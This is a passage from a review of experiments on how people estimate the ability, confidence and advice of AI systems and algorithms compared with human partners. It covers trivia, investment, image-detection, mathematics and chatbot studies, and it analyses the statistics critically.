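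Participants seem to have penalised algorithms more than people for some incorrect forecasts, but it is unclear which, because the paper gives two conflicting accounts. According to its abstract and discussion, they did so for mistakes they had agreed with. The learning rates support this account, because they were lower for people than for algorithms after such mistakes, and differed less after mistakes that participants had disagreed with. But the results section reports, based on a regression, that participants penalised algorithms more for mistakes they had *disagreed* with, and it describes the learning rates in the same way.

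These differences are also statistically fragile. The published p-values correspond to one-sided tests. In a two-sided test with 25 people, t must exceed about 2.06 to be significant at the 5% level, and the difference between people and algorithms for correct forecasts fell just short (t = 2.0). There is stronger evidence that agreement affected people and algorithms differently depending on whether the forecast was correct (F = 7.65).

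Because a bet shows only which side of a threshold a belief falls on, equal learning from past results doesn't guarantee equally accurate beliefs.

### Funds with the same returns

In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (2021), Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues asked online participants to follow four investment funds, two managed by humans and two by algorithms. In each of 24 rounds per fund, participants predicted the fund's next return on a scale from −6% to +6%, decided whether to invest, and then saw the result. They earned more for accurate predictions. Each human-managed fund had an algorithmic counterpart with almost identical returns.

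Across the 103 participants in the analysis, the average predicted return was 0.04 percentage points higher for algorithms than for people. The published standard deviation of 0.25 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.09, so any average difference was very small compared with the 12-point scale. Because the returns were nearly the same, the difference in bias was just as small. Participants also revised their predictions in much the same way for both, moving them by an average of 0.59 points for every point by which the last prediction had missed.

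Participants differed widely, but their differences cancelled out in the average. Of the 103 participants, 45 invested less often with algorithms than with humans, 46 invested more often with algorithms, and 12 showed no difference. Those who avoided algorithms gave more weight to an algorithm's disappointing returns, and those who preferred algorithms gave less. Two people could therefore see the same record and form different expectations.

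Participants' expectations only partly explained whether they invested with a human or an algorithm. Fenneman and colleagues also calculated each participant's threshold, the predicted return at which they were equally likely to invest or not. Some people had a higher threshold for algorithms than for humans. This difference in thresholds was unrelated to the difference in predictions (r = 0.002). It explained 47% of the variation in investment, compared with 19% for the difference in predictions, although much of that gap is due to one unusual participant. Someone who avoids an algorithmic fund may therefore expect the same return from it as from a human one.

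The order in which people met the managers also affected their investments. Participants who started with an algorithm later invested in algorithms 6.9 percentage points more often than in humans, while those who started with a human invested in algorithms 3.3 points less often. Fenneman and colleagues had not predicted this and suggest that people treat the first kind of manager they meet as normal and require more from the other kind. Differences in the thresholds accounted for most of the effect.

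The experiment is a weak test of how people judge skill. The human managers had picked from stocks with nearly identical returns, so they had no opportunity to show skill. Participants could predict the next return from the fund's past ups and downs without forming a view of its manager. If they did, their predictions would be the same for humans and algorithms even if people judge the two differently elsewhere.

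### Predicting individual successes and failures

A person who knows how often a partner succeeds still has to recognise when it is about to fail. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human control redressed* with a computer game in which a player lands a spaceship between two flags on the moon. After playing 30 rounds, 119 students watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the student predicted whether the landing would succeed. In both sets of recordings, 60% of the landings succeeded.

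Students who knew which operator they were watching correctly predicted 61.6% of the AI's successes and 54.2% of its failures, compared with 69.8% and 65.9% for the human. The index of discrimination, which for yes-or-no predictions is the average of the two percentages, was about 0.58 for the AI and 0.68 for the human. Blind guessing gives 0.5. Overall, the students predicted about 59% of the AI's landings correctly, slightly fewer than if they had always predicted success.

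Other students, who did not know who was flying, also predicted the AI less accurately than the human, with an index of 0.58 compared with 0.66, so the gap was not due to what students thought about AI. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to flying style. Humans usually tried to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, whereas the AI tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground towards the pad. A half-finished AI landing that looked like a failure by human standards could therefore end in a normal success.

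This fits the possibility that people use the same rule for every partner and that the rule works less well for machines. The difficulty may come from how the AI flies rather than from its being a machine, so a human who flew the same way might be just as hard to predict. In most jobs, however, machines work in their own way, so the people who supervise them face the same difficulty whatever the cause.

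The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. They estimated their success to be about the same for both operators (p = 0.82 for those who knew who was flying). Students who landed more often in the game were more confident that they could predict others, but they were no better at it. Because the students received no feedback on their predictions, the experiment doesn't show how well they would have learned to predict an unfamiliar operator with practice.

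### Does a machine partner ever make learning easier?

In one set of experiments, people learned more accurately when their partner was not human. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024), in *What to Blame?*, studied feedback that depends on two people's abilities, such as a team's overall result. Each member must work out how much of the result was due to her and how much to her teammate. With a human teammate, participants revised their beliefs in a biased way. The bias disappeared in a follow-up experiment that replaced the teammate with a "random fundamental", a quantity that stood in for the teammate's ability.

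The University of Portsmouth's press summary, *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), calls this replacement a "virtual robot" and reports 426 students in total. With a human partner, students gave good news about themselves and their partner more weight than bad news. They were then too reluctant to swap partners, even when a new one might have been better. With the "robot", they gave good and bad news similar weight and formed more accurate beliefs about their own performance.

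This is weak evidence about machines, because a random quantity, unlike a program, doesn't answer questions or make mistakes. It does show that judgments of people are biased too. People may overrate a human teammate because thinking well of the teammate helps them think well of themselves, and they may have less reason to do this with a machine.

Other experiments show that people can learn a lot about a machine from its behaviour, although their published summaries mention no human partner for comparison. In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?*, participants played a video game that required physical reasoning. Each worked with one of four artificial partners, which suggested a move every round and learned as the game went on. Participants could accept or change each suggestion. Their changes showed that they drew sophisticated inferences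 about their partner's competence from its past behaviour. Judging a partner that learns is harder than judging one with fixed ability, because old results become a poor guide as the partner improves.

Surdel, Bigman and colleagues (2024), in *Judging Robot Ability*, found that once people had formed a strong first impression of a robot's competence, they gave too much weight to signs of competence when they revised it. In six studies with 2,660 participants in total, people played a competitive game against a robot and then reported how competent they thought it was. The studies also measured implicit impressions, without asking for an opinion directly, and found no such bias. People's stated opinions of a robot may therefore differ from their implicit impressions of it. The bias is also the opposite of what one would expect if people always judged machines mainly by their mistakes.

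### When the machine is better than the human

No single experiment here settles whether people learn a machine's ability less accurately than a person's. Kelly and colleagues, Fenneman and colleagues, and Kandul and colleagues all matched the performance of the human and machine partners, so none of them reports the absolute error in people's ability estimates for a human and a better-performing machine.

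Results for matched partners can't simply be extended to that case. Suppose an observer expects a human to score 60 and a machine to score 80, and gives her expectation a weight of 0.4 and the partner's real performance a weight of 0.6. Her errors depend on how good the partner really is:

| True score | Estimate for a human | Error | Estimate for a machine | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | +4 | 62 | +12 |
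| 70 | 66 | −4 | 74 | +4 |
| 90 | 78 | −12 | 86 | −4 |

She learns about both partners at the same rate and always rates the machine eight points higher than an equally good human. Yet she judges a weak machine less accurately than a weak human, the two equally accurately when both score 70, and an excellent machine more accurately than an excellent human. If the human scores 70 and the machine 90, her estimate of each is off by four points. If she had also expected 60 from the machine, she would have underestimated it by 12 points.

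High expectations can therefore make people's judgments more accurate when a machine performs well. The workers who put AI 3.0 points above themselves in January 2023 were judging language models that answered between 44% and 78% of trivia questions correctly. Current models are much stronger, so the same expectation might now be accurate or even too low. The size of the error that Kelly and colleagues found is specific to the models they used. The tendency to expect similar performance across topics could persist with newer models, because a system can improve at everything and still be much better at some things than others.

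Some evidence suggests that people can think less of a machine after it does well. *Emotionless competition at work*, an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that people lost trust in an AI's competence even though it had performed better than human counterparts. This happened even when the AI had shown its superiority at poker, which was unrelated to the task that followed. Because the finding concerns perceived competence, people's judgments may have become more accurate, falling from much too high to slightly too high, or less accurate, falling from about right to too low.

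## What changes the estimate when performance stays the same?

In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, workers who had seen a strong AI partner's true scores for 16 rounds still rated it slightly above an equally good person. Other researchers have made the partners' behaviour identical, usually by showing participants answers from a single program under different labels. If people then rate the partners differently, the difference must come from something other than performance, such as the word "robot", a picture or a manner of speaking.

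Such a difference may come from prior beliefs, which should count for less the more an observer sees of a partner. Suppose she expects a person to get 60% right and a machine to get 80%, and gives each expectation as much weight as ten observed answers. After she has watched n answers from each of two equally good partners, her estimates differ by this many percentage points:

gap = (80 − 60) × 10 / (10 + n)

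The gap would be 20 points at the start, 10 after ten answers and 2 after ninety. So if prior beliefs cause the gap, it should shrink as people see more answers, whereas a fixed habit of rating machines higher would leave it unchanged.

### How confident does a machine seem?

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments of this kind. Most measured perceived confidence, meaning how sure a partner seems to be of a particular choice. Perceived confidence differs from perceived ability, since a partner can be confident and wrong, but people are usually surer when they are right. Participants also rated each partner's overall competence at the end.

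In the first experiment, 113 online participants repeatedly picked which of two black-and-white noise images contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched two partners do the same task, one presented as another person and one as a robot. After each of a partner's choices, they rated that partner's confidence from 0 to 100. A program generated both partners' choices from one earlier participant's record, using the same rules for accuracy and speed.

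Participants gave the robot an average confidence rating of 54.2 and the person 45.7. They also rated the robot more competent (d = 0.70) and more trustworthy (d = 0.33), where d is the average difference between each participant's ratings of the robot and the person, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a normal curve, about three in four participants rated the robot more competent.

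Participants thought a partner was more confident when it answered quickly and when it was right (55.3, compared with 44.6 when it was wrong). Presenting the partner as a robot raised its perceived confidence by 8.5 points, not much less than the 10.7 points for a correct answer.

Their ratings also followed the difficulty of the task less closely for the robot. When the pattern became one percentage point easier to see, they raised their rating by 0.78 points for the person and 0.43 for the robot. This resembles the trivia result, in which workers expected an AI to do about equally well across topics.

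Colombatto and Fleming call the higher ratings an illusion of confidence. But their published analysis compares the two sets of ratings with each other, not with the confidence the program assigned to each choice, so it doesn't show which partner participants misjudged.

The next experiments varied the partners' behaviour, the label and the task:

| Task | Label for the machine | Rated confidence: machine | Rated confidence: person | Difference in competence (d) |
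|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, with human-like behaviour | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 | 0.70 |
| Finding a pattern, with fast, machine-like behaviour | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 | 0.64 |
| The same, without pictures of the partners | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 | 0.83 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 | 0.63 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.10 |

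The advantage for machines remained without the pictures, so it didn't depend on a robot's appearance. It also appeared in a general knowledge task about countries, where 59 participants saw an earlier participant's actual answers, randomly attributed to either "another participant" or "a computer algorithm". The confidence gap there was only four points and just reached significance (p = 0.036).

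The result is probably less certain than that p-value implies. The analysis used thousands of individual ratings and let participants differ in their average rating, but not in how strongly they reacted to the label. The competence test avoids this problem because it used one difference score per participant, and it found a clear advantage for the algorithm.

A fifth experiment tested whether people would also follow the machine more. After choosing an image, 52 participants saw the choice of a partner, either another participant or an algorithm, and could change their own. They disagreed with their partner on 36% of trials and switched to the partner's choice in about 30% of those disagreements. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants switched more often when the partner was an algorithm. The size of this effect is unclear because the averages published from the statistical model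 imply that participants switched in most disagreements, which conflicts with the 30% figure.

### Do prior beliefs cause the gap?

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at detecting images but not at reading emotions, and that this explains why the gap disappeared for faces. To test whether beliefs about accuracy can change perceived confidence, they ran a final experiment with two algorithms and no human partner. First, 57 participants watched each algorithm make 44 choices and saw whether each choice was right. One algorithm got 79% right and the other 54%. Participants then watched more choices without feedback and rated the algorithms' confidence. This time, both algorithms got 65% right.

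Participants rated the previously better algorithm's confidence at 58.9 and the other's at 55.1. Because the experimenters had created the difference in beliefs, this is good evidence that believing an algorithm is more accurate can make it seem more confident. At the end, participants also correctly rated the previously better algorithm as more competent (d = 0.67), since it had got about 72% of its choices right over the whole experiment, compared with about 60% for the other.

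Prior beliefs may not explain the whole gap between robots and people. A 25-percentage-point difference in observed accuracy changed the confidence ratings by less than four points, while the robot label changed them by more than eight. For beliefs about accuracy alone to explain this, participants would have had to expect robots to perform far better than people. Colombatto and Fleming acknowledge that people may also see AI as generally more confident, or may assume that a machine reaches its answers by logic and a person by intuition.

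The gap shrank as participants watched, which is what an explanation based on prior beliefs predicts. It was widest when participants began rating each partner, particularly among those who had watched the person first, and it did not disappear over 88 choices per partner. Every 11 trials, participants received a score for how well they were guessing the partner's confidence, but the score didn't show whether their guesses were too high or too low. Colombatto and Fleming therefore think people adjusted mainly because the machine made mistakes they hadn't expected.

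The results for emotions are harder to interpret. Participants who watched the algorithm first rated the person as more confident (73.2 compared with 68.9), while those who watched the person first rated the algorithm as more confident (71.0 compared with 67.4). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that participants began with more faith in people and lost some of it when they saw a person make surprising choices. But the second partner got the higher rating in both orders, and ratings rose over time for both partners, which could explain much of the pattern.

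### Who changes people's minds?

If people think a machine is more capable, they should also follow it more. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2023), in *Social Influence Under Uncertainty in Interaction with Peers, Robots and Computers*, compared three groups of 25 people. One group believed their partner was another participant, one a humanoid robot and one a computer. Two dots appeared briefly on a screen, and participants touched a third point to reproduce the distance between them. They then saw their partner's estimate and gave a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. The same algorithm produced the estimates for all three partners, and participants never learned how accurate they or their partners were.

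Participants moved 35% of the way towards the robot's estimate, 26% of the way towards the computer's and 23% of the way towards the person's. The robot had significantly more influence than the other two partners, whose influence did not differ significantly (p = 0.397). So describing a partner as a machine had little effect by itself here. The robot group had also met their partner before the task, when a research robot called iCub turned to face them, greeted them and announced that they would play a game together. That meeting could explain the robot's extra influence just as well as beliefs about robots in general could. The comparison also combines data from two earlier studies, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, although they were about equally good at the task.

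The differences narrowed over 66 rounds. According to the fitted trends, influence changed as follows:

| Supposed partner | Influence at the start | Influence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| Computer | 24.3% | 28.1% |
| Person | 21.0% | 24.7% |

The robot's lead over the person fell from about 15 points to 9. Most of the change came from the person and the computer gaining influence, since the robot's decline was too small to be significant. Zonca and colleagues describe this as an effect of feedback, but the feedback was only the partner's estimates. Participants could see how far the partner disagreed with them, but not who was right.

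The size of the first disagreement seems to have affected how much people later followed their partners. When the partner's first estimate was far from the participant's own, people in the robot group went on to follow their partner much more than the other groups did. After a small first disagreement, the groups did not differ significantly. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people took a large disagreement with the robot as a sign that they should listen to it, but took the same disagreement with a person or a computer as a sign that the partner was unreliable. If that's right, prior beliefs affect how people interpret new evidence about a partner's ability, as well as their initial estimate of it. The groups in this analysis had only about a dozen people each, so the finding needs to be replicated.

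None of the groups followed their partner enough. The partner's estimates were off by 10% of the true distance on average, and the participants' own by about 20%. If both sets of errors are independent and centred on the truth, the most accurate final answer gives the partner a weight of

0.20² / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.8

The robot group came closest to this, at 0.35, so whatever made them favour the robot brought them closer to the right value. Yet participants in all three groups thought themselves at least as accurate as their partner. On a ten-point scale, they rated their own estimates between 6.2 and 6.4 on average, the robot's 6.2, and the computer's and the person's 5.5. The ratings of the three partners did not differ significantly, so the experiment shows a difference in reliance more clearly than a difference in perceived ability.

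How much a person follows advice may also be a better guide to their opinion of a machine than to their opinion of a colleague. In the robot and computer groups, participants who rated their partner higher relative to themselves followed its advice more. There was no such relation in the human group, which Zonca and colleagues attribute to social norms, such as the wish to get along with a partner who can see one's final answer.

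### Less confidence beside a machine

A partner's supposed identity can also affect what people think of their own answers. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024) asked 14 adults which of two patches of moving dots was moving in a direction closer to vertical. Participants said whether they were sure of their answer, saw their partner's answer, and could then change their own. The partner was supposedly another participant in some blocks of trials and a machine learning algorithm in others. A program gave both partners the same accuracy, averaging 90%.

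Participants were sure of 59% of their answers when they worked with the machine and 63% when they worked with the person. Their first answers were about equally accurate with either partner, and they reported their confidence before they saw the partner's answer on that trial. When the partner disagreed, they switched to the machine's answer 54% of the time and to the person's 35%.

Switching made participants more accurate. Overall, they got 76% of their first answers right, while their final answers were 87% correct with the machine and 82% correct with the person. They would have reached 90% by copying all of their partner's answers, so they relied too little on both partners, and less on the person. As with iCub, preferring the machine brought people closer to the best strategy only because the experimenters had made the partner more accurate than the participants. With a partner who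 was right half the time, the same preference would have lowered their accuracy.

None of this measured what participants thought of the machine's ability. Interviewed by Dolan (2025) for *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, Sanchez speculates that participants assumed the machine was better at the task and lowered their own confidence to rely on it more. He adds that they were explicitly told the machine performed at the same level as a human. The only description of its ability reported in the published methods is that the algorithm was "not infallible", like a human participant. If participants heard nothing else, they were not told to expect equal performance and could reasonably have assumed the machine would do better.

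The experiment had 14 participants, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger one. The analysis of switching also did not allow for differences in how strongly participants reacted to the partner's identity, which is also a weakness of Colombatto and Fleming's confidence ratings.

### Why does generative AI get lower ratings?

Machines did at least as well as people in all of these experiments. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports lower ratings for an AI. In the first experiment, 1,003 Americans read a short answer to a broad question about a societal problem, such as how to prepare for a pandemic. Either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or a human expert had written the answer. Some participants learned that the author was a "human expert" or a "knowledgeable artificial intelligence bot", and others learned nothing about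 the author.

Without a label, participants rated the AI's competence at 5.35 and the human's at 5.32 on a seven-point scale. With labels, the ratings were 4.95 for the AI and 5.47 for the human. That gap, about 0.46 standard deviations, is almost the same as the average in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which included no generative AI. But the labels did not meaningfully change what participants thought of the text or whether they would share it.

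The same pattern appeared in two experiments on personal goals such as saving money or quitting smoking, with 501 and 800 participants. All participants read advice from ChatGPT, but only some were told that ChatGPT wrote it. Those who were told rated the author's competence lower (5.24 compared with 5.67, and 5.32 compared with 5.62), but they did not rate the advice itself lower. It remained unclear whether the label made them slightly less willing to follow the advice.

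If people combine evidence with prior beliefs, it makes sense that they can think less of an author without thinking less of what the author wrote. A reader can inspect a text directly, so she doesn't need to rely much on her beliefs about the author. To judge the author's competence, she has to guess how well it would do on other questions, and one short text is little evidence of that. She may even have been right to rate GPT-3.5 below an expert in pandemic preparedness, but competence ratings can't settle whether she was.

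A low opinion of the author matters most when people must choose an adviser before they see the advice. In the last experiment by Böhm and colleagues, 1,004 participants read one text by an AI and one by a human expert without knowing which was which, and rated the AI's text higher on average (5.42 compared with 5.01). They then chose an adviser for another topic. Participants who had learned who wrote the texts were more likely to choose the AI than those who had not (32% compared with 23%), but most still chose the human expert. Among those who had learned, the more they had preferred the AI's text, the more likely they were to choose the AI.

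### Does the type of task explain the conflict?

One possible explanation is that people trust machines with questions that have a definite answer and people with questions that don't. Colombatto and Fleming's results fit this, because the machine's advantage disappeared when the task changed from patterns and populations to emotions. So do Böhm and colleagues' results, since nobody can say exactly what the right answer to global warming is. But the experiments differ in other ways too:

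| Experiment | Task | Human for comparison | Did each participant judge both? | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | Patterns, populations | Another participant | Yes | More competent |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Emotions | Another participant | Yes | No clear difference |
| Zonca and colleagues | Distances | Another participant | No | More influence for the robot, but not clearly for the computer |
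| Sanchez and colleagues | Moving dots | Another participant | Yes | More influence |
| Böhm and colleagues | Advice on society's problems | An expert | No | Less competent |

Only Colombatto and Fleming changed the type of task while keeping the same kind of human partner, and their comparison is imperfect. They planned the emotion experiment in April 2024, about a year after the other two tasks, and opinions of AI may have changed in between. Switching to the emotion task removed the machine's advantage but did not put it behind the human. The machine fell behind only in the experiments by Böhm and colleagues, where the human was an expert rather than an anonymous participant. People may expect a computer to do better than a stranger from an online panel and worse than a specialist, whatever the task.

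The two experiments that used only AI texts don't rule this out, because readers who see no label may assume a human author. In the first experiment, participants who saw no label guessed who had written the text on a scale from 1 ("definitely a human") to 7 ("definitely an artificial intelligence"). Their average was about 3.3, slightly towards a human. Telling readers that the author was an AI may therefore have changed what they compared the text with.

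The distance experiment is also hard to explain by the task alone, because distances have a definite answer and the plain computer still had no clear advantage over the person. Each participant in that experiment dealt with one partner, whereas participants in the experiments with patterns and moving dots met both a machine and a person. Seeing both may lead people to think about how they differ. This would fit Colombatto and Fleming's finding that the gap was widest when participants had just watched a person. But Zonca and colleagues had only 25 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a modest advantage for the computer.

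The type of task and the choice of human to compare with the machine probably each explain part of the conflict. To separate their effects, experimenters would have to give people a task that has a definite answer, with either an anonymous partner, an expert or a machine, and repeat the experiment with a task that doesn't have one.

### Do longer explanations make a language model seem more accurate?

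A language model can also give the same answer in different words. The model has an internal probability that each answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well the text conveys that probability. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

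In two experiments, 301 participants read questions and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The multiple-choice questions came from a test so hard that people without expert knowledge do little better than guessing, so most participants had to rely on the explanation. In an invented example from the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, while a reader of its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 95%.

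Steyvers and colleagues call this difference between the model's confidence and readers' confidence the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than readers' estimates do. Those probabilities may indicate that an answer is doubtful even when the model's explanation gives readers no warning.

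Readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence.

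The effect of length is better evidence of misjudgment than the overestimate is. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the journal version, it said that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, including many on which their confidence was low. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of these questions correctly, Google's PaLM2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. If the models do better on ordinary questions, a reader who knew their usual accuracy would have overestimated them here without misreading anything. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were more confident in longer explanations.

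The models tested were all released by 2024, so, as in the trivia experiment, the size of the error may differ for newer models. The effect of length could persist, because it depends on what readers take as a sign of knowledge.

A long explanation from a person may be a reasonable sign that the answer is right, since someone who can explain an answer in detail often knows the subject. But a language model can write several fluent paragraphs in support of a wrong answer. Response time could mislead people in a similar way. Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment took a quick answer as a sign of confidence. This works for people, who hesitate when they are unsure, but a program's speed may depend on its hardware. Steyvers and colleagues did not include explanations written by people, so their results can't show whether readers would make the same mistake about a person who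 gives a long explanation.

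## Do people expect machines to find the same tasks hard as humans do?

People judge one another by which tasks they fail. A cook who burns toast makes a worse impression than one whose soufflé collapses, because almost anyone who can make a soufflé can make toast. Tasks that are hard for one person tend to be hard for others, so a single success or failure is evidence of how a person will do on other tasks. Projection of human difficulty means applying this rule to machines, by expecting the same tasks to be easy or hard for a machine as for people.

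Suppose half of all people are strong at a certain job and half are weak. Strong people get 96% of easy tasks and 60% of hard tasks right, and weak people get 80% and 20%. An observer watches a stranger attempt one easy task and fail. Strong people fail 4% of easy tasks and weak people fail 20%, so the chance that the stranger is strong is 4 / (4 + 20), or 17%. If the stranger had failed a hard task instead, the chance would be 40 / (40 + 80), or 33%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

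| What the observer sees | Chance that the stranger is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Failure on an easy task | 17% | 27% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

Now the observer watches a machine that gets 80% of tasks right, whether they are easy or hard. It fails an easy task, and she concludes that it would get only 27% of hard tasks right. Because of that failure, she gives the hard tasks to a randomly chosen person, who gets 40% of them right, half as many as the machine would have.

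More evidence changes her error but doesn't remove it. If she watches the machine get 40 out of 50 easy tasks and 40 out of 50 hard tasks right, she will be almost certain that it is strong, because a weak person would hardly ever do so well on hard tasks. She will then expect it to get 96% of easy tasks right, which is 16 points too high, and 60% of hard ones, which is 20 points too low. She is still wrong because the machine doesn't match the pattern of a strong person or a weak one, though the strong pattern is closer.

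### A model of projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) turned this inference into a general model. A partner's chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the task's difficulty. As tasks get harder, a strong partner's chance of success must also shrink proportionally less than a weak partner's. In the example, strong people are 1.2 times as likely as weak people to succeed on an easy task and three times as likely on a hard one. A matching condition makes failures more informative when the task is easy. The logistic formula that Kelly and colleagues fitted to their trivia data satisfies both conditions.

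Dreyfuss and Raux then add projection:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

A person with λ = 0 knows which tasks are hard for the AI, and a person with λ = 1 assumes they are exactly the tasks that are hard for people. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that people start from human difficulty and then receive an unreliable signal about how hard tasks are for the AI. λ should be larger when the signal is less reliable, so people who know little about a machine should project human difficulty onto it more.

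On this account, projection can be sensible when people know little about a machine, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. Someone who ignored how hard humans find tasks and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the wrong generalisations, but might learn more slowly. Which approach works better depends on how closely the machine's errors follow what humans find difficult.

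### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which a machine's errors did not depend on how hard humans found them. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools, and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adult online participants who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92%. In August 2023, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got 82% of the problems right, while the participants got about two thirds right. ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

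In December 2023, participants each answered ten problems. After each problem, they estimated the chance that either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had got it right, and they could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. The experimenters didn't tell either group about the other condition, and they never mentioned difficulty.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right, but only because their overestimates on easy problems cancelled out their underestimates on hard ones. They gave it around a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when it actually solved about 80% of both.

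When a problem's difficulty rose by ten points, participants lowered their estimates by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The true drop was ten points for a person, by definition, and close to zero for ChatGPT. Participants therefore reacted too little to difficulty when judging people and too much when judging ChatGPT, by similar amounts. Their estimates were much better at predicting which problems people would solve than which ones ChatGPT would solve. Much of that difference was unavoidable, because a problem's difficulty for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would miss it.

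The smaller drop for ChatGPT might mean that participants projected only part of human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another explanation, that participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics in general. Someone considered excellent should seem only a little less likely to solve a hard problem than an easy one. Among the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about people, estimates for people fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, much as they did for ChatGPT. Selecting optimists afterwards gives weaker evidence than creating optimism by experiment, but the result is consistent with nearly full projection.

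In the second part of the experiment, each participant estimated the partner's chance on a very hard problem, saw how the partner had done on one other problem, and revised the estimate. There were 231 participants in the human group and 809 in the ChatGPT group. As the model predicts, successes on harder problems raised estimates more, and failures on easier problems lowered them more. Multiplying the published coefficients by the gaps in difficulty between the easy and hard problems gives the approximate size of these effects:

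| Comparison | Human partner | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gain after a hard success rather than an easy one | 16 points | 13 points |
| Extra loss after an easy failure rather than a hard one | 11 points | 5 points |

Participants lowered their expectations of ChatGPT after it failed easy problems, apparently by less than they did for a person, but this difference is too uncertain to rely on. Successes mattered more than failures, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this may be partly because people also generalise directly between similar problems. Participants had to predict performance on a hard problem, so success on another hard problem may have counted both as a sign of ability and as an example of a similar problem solved.

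A current model would probably solve nearly all of these school problems, so the same estimates would now be too low for all of them, especially the hard ones.

### All or nothing

Someone who believes that a single ability determines performance on every task will expect a machine that beats people at hard tasks to beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show that a manager who reasons this way can never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task. If she gives it only the hard tasks and it outperforms her staff, she infers that it has more ability than they do and gives it the easy tasks as well. If it does worse, she stops using it. Not using AI at all is always stable, because a manager who gives it no work never sees a result that could correct her low opinion of it.

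They tested part of this prediction in August 2024. Participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and saw whether the answer was correct. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After 60 problems, participants decided who would solve ten more of each kind. The best choice was people for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones, which would give an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using only the AI would give 13.2, and using only people would give 10.1. Rejecting the AI therefore reduced the expected number of correct answers much more than overusing it did.

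Half of the 117 participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half met a "black box", described without any reference to humans. If human-like presentation encourages people to apply rules they learned with humans, as CASA would suggest, participants should project more onto Morgan. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group (p = 0.016), and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% (p = 0.046).

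The first of these results is better supported than the second. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants were also less likely to choose the AI for everything when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Participants also expected less of the black box from the start, which alone could have reduced its use. After the researchers adjusted for these expectations, the difference in overuse was still about 20 percentage points.

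Participants' estimates also fit the proposed cause. Those who thought Morgan was good at one kind of problem tended to think it was good at the other, much as workers in the trivia experiment had assumed about AI partners. For the black box, participants' estimates on one kind of problem were, by the end, unrelated to their estimates on the other.

### Absurd answers from a parenting chatbot

A mistake can also seem inhuman because of what the answer contains. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matched each user's question to the closest one in a prepared collection and displayed that question's answer, which people had checked. When it failed, it usually gave good advice about something the user hadn't asked about.

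Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of useless answers in which one misunderstanding was more reasonable than the other. For example, one user asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat would be useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food would be equally useless and much stranger. The researchers asked parents to rate how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question that way. They kept five pairs whose answers were equally useless but differed clearly in how reasonable the misunderstanding seemed.

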